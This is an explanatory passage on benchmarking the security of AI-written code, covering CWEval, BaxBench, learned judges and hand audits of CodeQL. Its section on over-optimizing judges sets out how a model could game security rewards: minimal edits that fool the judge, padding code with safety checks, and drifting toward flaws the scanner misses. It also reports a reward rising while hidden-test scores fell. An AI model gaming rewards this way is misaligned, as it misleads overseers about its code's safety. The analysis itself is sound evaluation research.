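In October 2026, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, published CWEval results for 32 models, with 100 programs per task from each. The prompts didn't mention security. The table shows the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test, with some figures calculated from the published differences between models:

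| Model | Released | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper version | July 2026 | about 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | about 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper version | August 2026 | about 23% |

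About 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, but nearly a third of those were insecure. The model still wrote more secure code than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced working programs only 69% of the time. In a separate test by Kadam, 75% of the programs Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for CWEval worked and were secure without revision.

These scores may be inflated for newer models because the tasks have been public since January 2025 and could have entered the training data. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that such exposure can't explain the flaws that remain. Almost every model still fails to remove line breaks from user input before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

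The scores also depend on what the prompt contains. In one group of Python tasks, the program must read YAML data, and the prompt imports an unsafe loader. About four in five of the samples the researchers inspected used that loader and were insecure, while the rest called a safe function. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, no working program had the flaw. A fair test of training therefore needs to use the same prompts before and after.

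### Live attacks on complete applications

*BaxBench* (2025) tests complete web applications instead of single functions. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Its test software starts each application, checks that it works and then attacks it with exploits that experts wrote in advance. The attacks go through the application's web interface, so the same exploit can work against applications written in different languages.

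This can expose flaws in how the parts of an application fit together, such as the missing permission check on the invoice page. A successful exploit is also unlikely to be a false alarm.

A failed exploit is much weaker evidence. The attack may never reach the vulnerable part of the application, or a small change in the code may defeat that attack but not a similar one. The share of working applications that survive the exploits is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

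Broken applications also survive attacks, as in the Bandit-guided revision loop that left only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications working. Passing the functional tests doesn't show that an application is secure either. In early 2025, *BaxBench* reported successful attacks on about half of the applications that worked. Kadam's more recent test found that 58.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's applications were both working and secure without revision.

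Live attacks take more work than function-level tests because every application needs its own isolated environment and every new scenario needs new exploits. They also don't show whether a scanner had flagged the flaw. To count silenced alerts, Lunghi and colleagues had to compare each program's scanner results with the outcome of its security check.

### Learned judges

A learned judge can assess a program without an expert writing a test for each task, which makes it practical as a training reward. Wu and colleagues trained the judge in their system, SecCoderX, first on GPT-4.1's explanations of why particular programs were or weren't vulnerable, then with reinforcement learning on labelled code. Naming one type of weakness in the prompt, so that the judge only has to check for that type, raised its average F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 64.0% to 67.9%. GPT-4.1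 scored 66.3%.

The average hides how often the judge flags safe code. If about half of the programs in each test set are vulnerable, which fits the published figures, then the precision and recall imply the following:

| Test set | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 81% | 80% |
| SVEN | 84% | 61% |
| ProSec | 89% | 68% |
| R2Vul | 71% | 27% |

On PrimeVul, the judge's verdict is almost useless for telling whether a program is vulnerable. This is a serious weakness because such data sets, as Wu and colleagues explain, typically pair vulnerable code with its repaired version, so the task is close to recognizing a fix. The judge does much better on R2Vul, but it was trained with reinforcement learning on other examples from that data set.

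A judge this noisy can still help in training. GRPO compares several programs for the same task, so the judge's general tendency to raise alarms partly cancels out. In the earlier results, training on the judge's verdict improved security on tests that run the code, though not equally for every model.

Token-level rewards are more specific. In SRCode, the method from Quan and colleagues, a stronger teacher model marks the tokens that make each program secure, and each marked token earns a fixed reward. If the teacher also finds vulnerabilities, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, which SRCode spreads evenly over the whole program. In the item search, the placeholder in a parameterized query could earn its own reward instead of sharing one score with the rest of the program.

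SRCode raised the number of CWEval C and C++ tasks that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved with working, secure code from 15 of 52 (28.9%) to 20 (38.5%). The same two-stage training without token-level rewards reached only 16 (30.8%), so those rewards may account for about four tasks. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's security knowledge limits the quality of training, but the paper's main text gives no error rate for the teacher.

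### Can a model over-optimize a judge?

A learned judge is a reward model, so the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured could also affect it. There is some evidence of this. When Le and colleagues trained a small model against the judge SecCodePRM, the training reward kept rising after the score on hidden tests started to fall.

Wu and colleagues guard against the simplest kind of gaming, in which the model deletes the code. Their reward compares each program with the original model's answer:

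```
reward = format + security + length
         + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

Format is 1 for a properly formatted answer, and security is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the number of lines stays between 30% below and 50% above the original, and −2 for much shorter or longer programs. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original structure remains. Some examples:

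| Answer | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original length, judge finds the flaw | any | 2 |
| Empty program, judge finds no flaw | 0 | −3 |
| Real fix of similar length, judge finds no flaw | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Flawed program of similar length, judge misses the flaw | 0.9 | 7.8 |

Deleting everything therefore scores worse than leaving the flaw in place. But the formula doesn't distinguish a real fix from a flaw the judge misses, and it gives a slightly higher score to whichever stays closer to the original. As a result, a tiny edit that changes the judge's verdict without removing the flaw can score higher than a repair that restructures the code.

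SRCode's reward could fail in a different way, because the total reward for marked tokens grows with their number, while the penalty for a flaw doesn't grow with program length. Unless developers cap that total, a flawed program full of safety checks could score higher than a short secure one, even if the teacher detects the flaw.

Neither paper's main results show whether models learned to do these things. Both methods improved scores on CWEval, which was not part of the reward, so any gaming did not cancel out the gains overall. Testing for over-optimization would require comparing the judge's score with the hidden-test score throughout training.

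### Checking samples by hand

A person can consider things that a fixed test can't, such as whether a dangerous-looking value could ever reach the vulnerable line. Sun and colleagues checked 40 programs this way, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They disagreed with CodeQL on three:

| | Program is insecure | Program is secure |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL raises an alert | 19 | 1 |
| CodeQL raises no alert | 2 | 18 |

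In the false alarm, CodeQL warned of a possible overflow, but the number was too short to fill the space reserved for it. In one of the missed flaws, a program requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded.

These counts give CodeQL a recall of 90.5%, much higher than in other studies. CodeQL flagged only 2 of 21 insecure programs in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on GitHub Copilot's code, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%, so CodeQL's recall was at most 25%.

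Part of the difference comes from how Sun and colleagues chose their sample. Half the programs in the sample were flagged, compared with only about a quarter in many of their experiments. If 100 of 400 programs are flagged and the error rates from the sample hold, 95 of the flagged programs and 30 of the others are insecure, so recall is 76%.

Their version of CodeQL also suited the tasks unusually well. Twelve of its 41 rules were written for particular test scenarios, and earlier researchers had already inspected the rules and reported two errors, which the CodeQL team fixed. The sample is also very small, and finding 2 flaws among 20 unflagged programs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

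Human judgement is also uncertain. Lunghi and colleagues' two experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, so a scanner isn't always wrong when a person disagrees with it.

### Why the error rate can change after training

Sun and colleagues edited their models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, not CodeQL's verdicts. Nothing in that process specifically favoured flaws that CodeQL misses. Rewarding a model for passing CodeQL does favour those flaws over the ones CodeQL catches, so an audit of these programs provides little evidence about a model trained that way.

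Suppose the 400 programs above were all answers to one task, and training only removed the flagged programs and kept the rest in the same proportions. The trained model would then write 400 unflagged programs, 40 of them insecure. The error rate among unflagged programs would stay at 10%, but unflagged flaws would rise from 30 to 40 and CodeQL's recall would fall from 76% to zero.

The 10% could also change. It would fall if the model learned to write secure code and rise if the model learned a style that CodeQL can't analyze. CodeQL would report 400 clean programs in either case, so researchers would have to audit the trained model's output.

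Such an audit would need far more than 40 programs. Researchers would need to inspect almost 700 unflagged programs from before training and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Firouzi and Ghafari's collection of 1,080 human-validated programs shows that audits on roughly this scale are possible, but it doesn't compare a model before and after training against a scanner.
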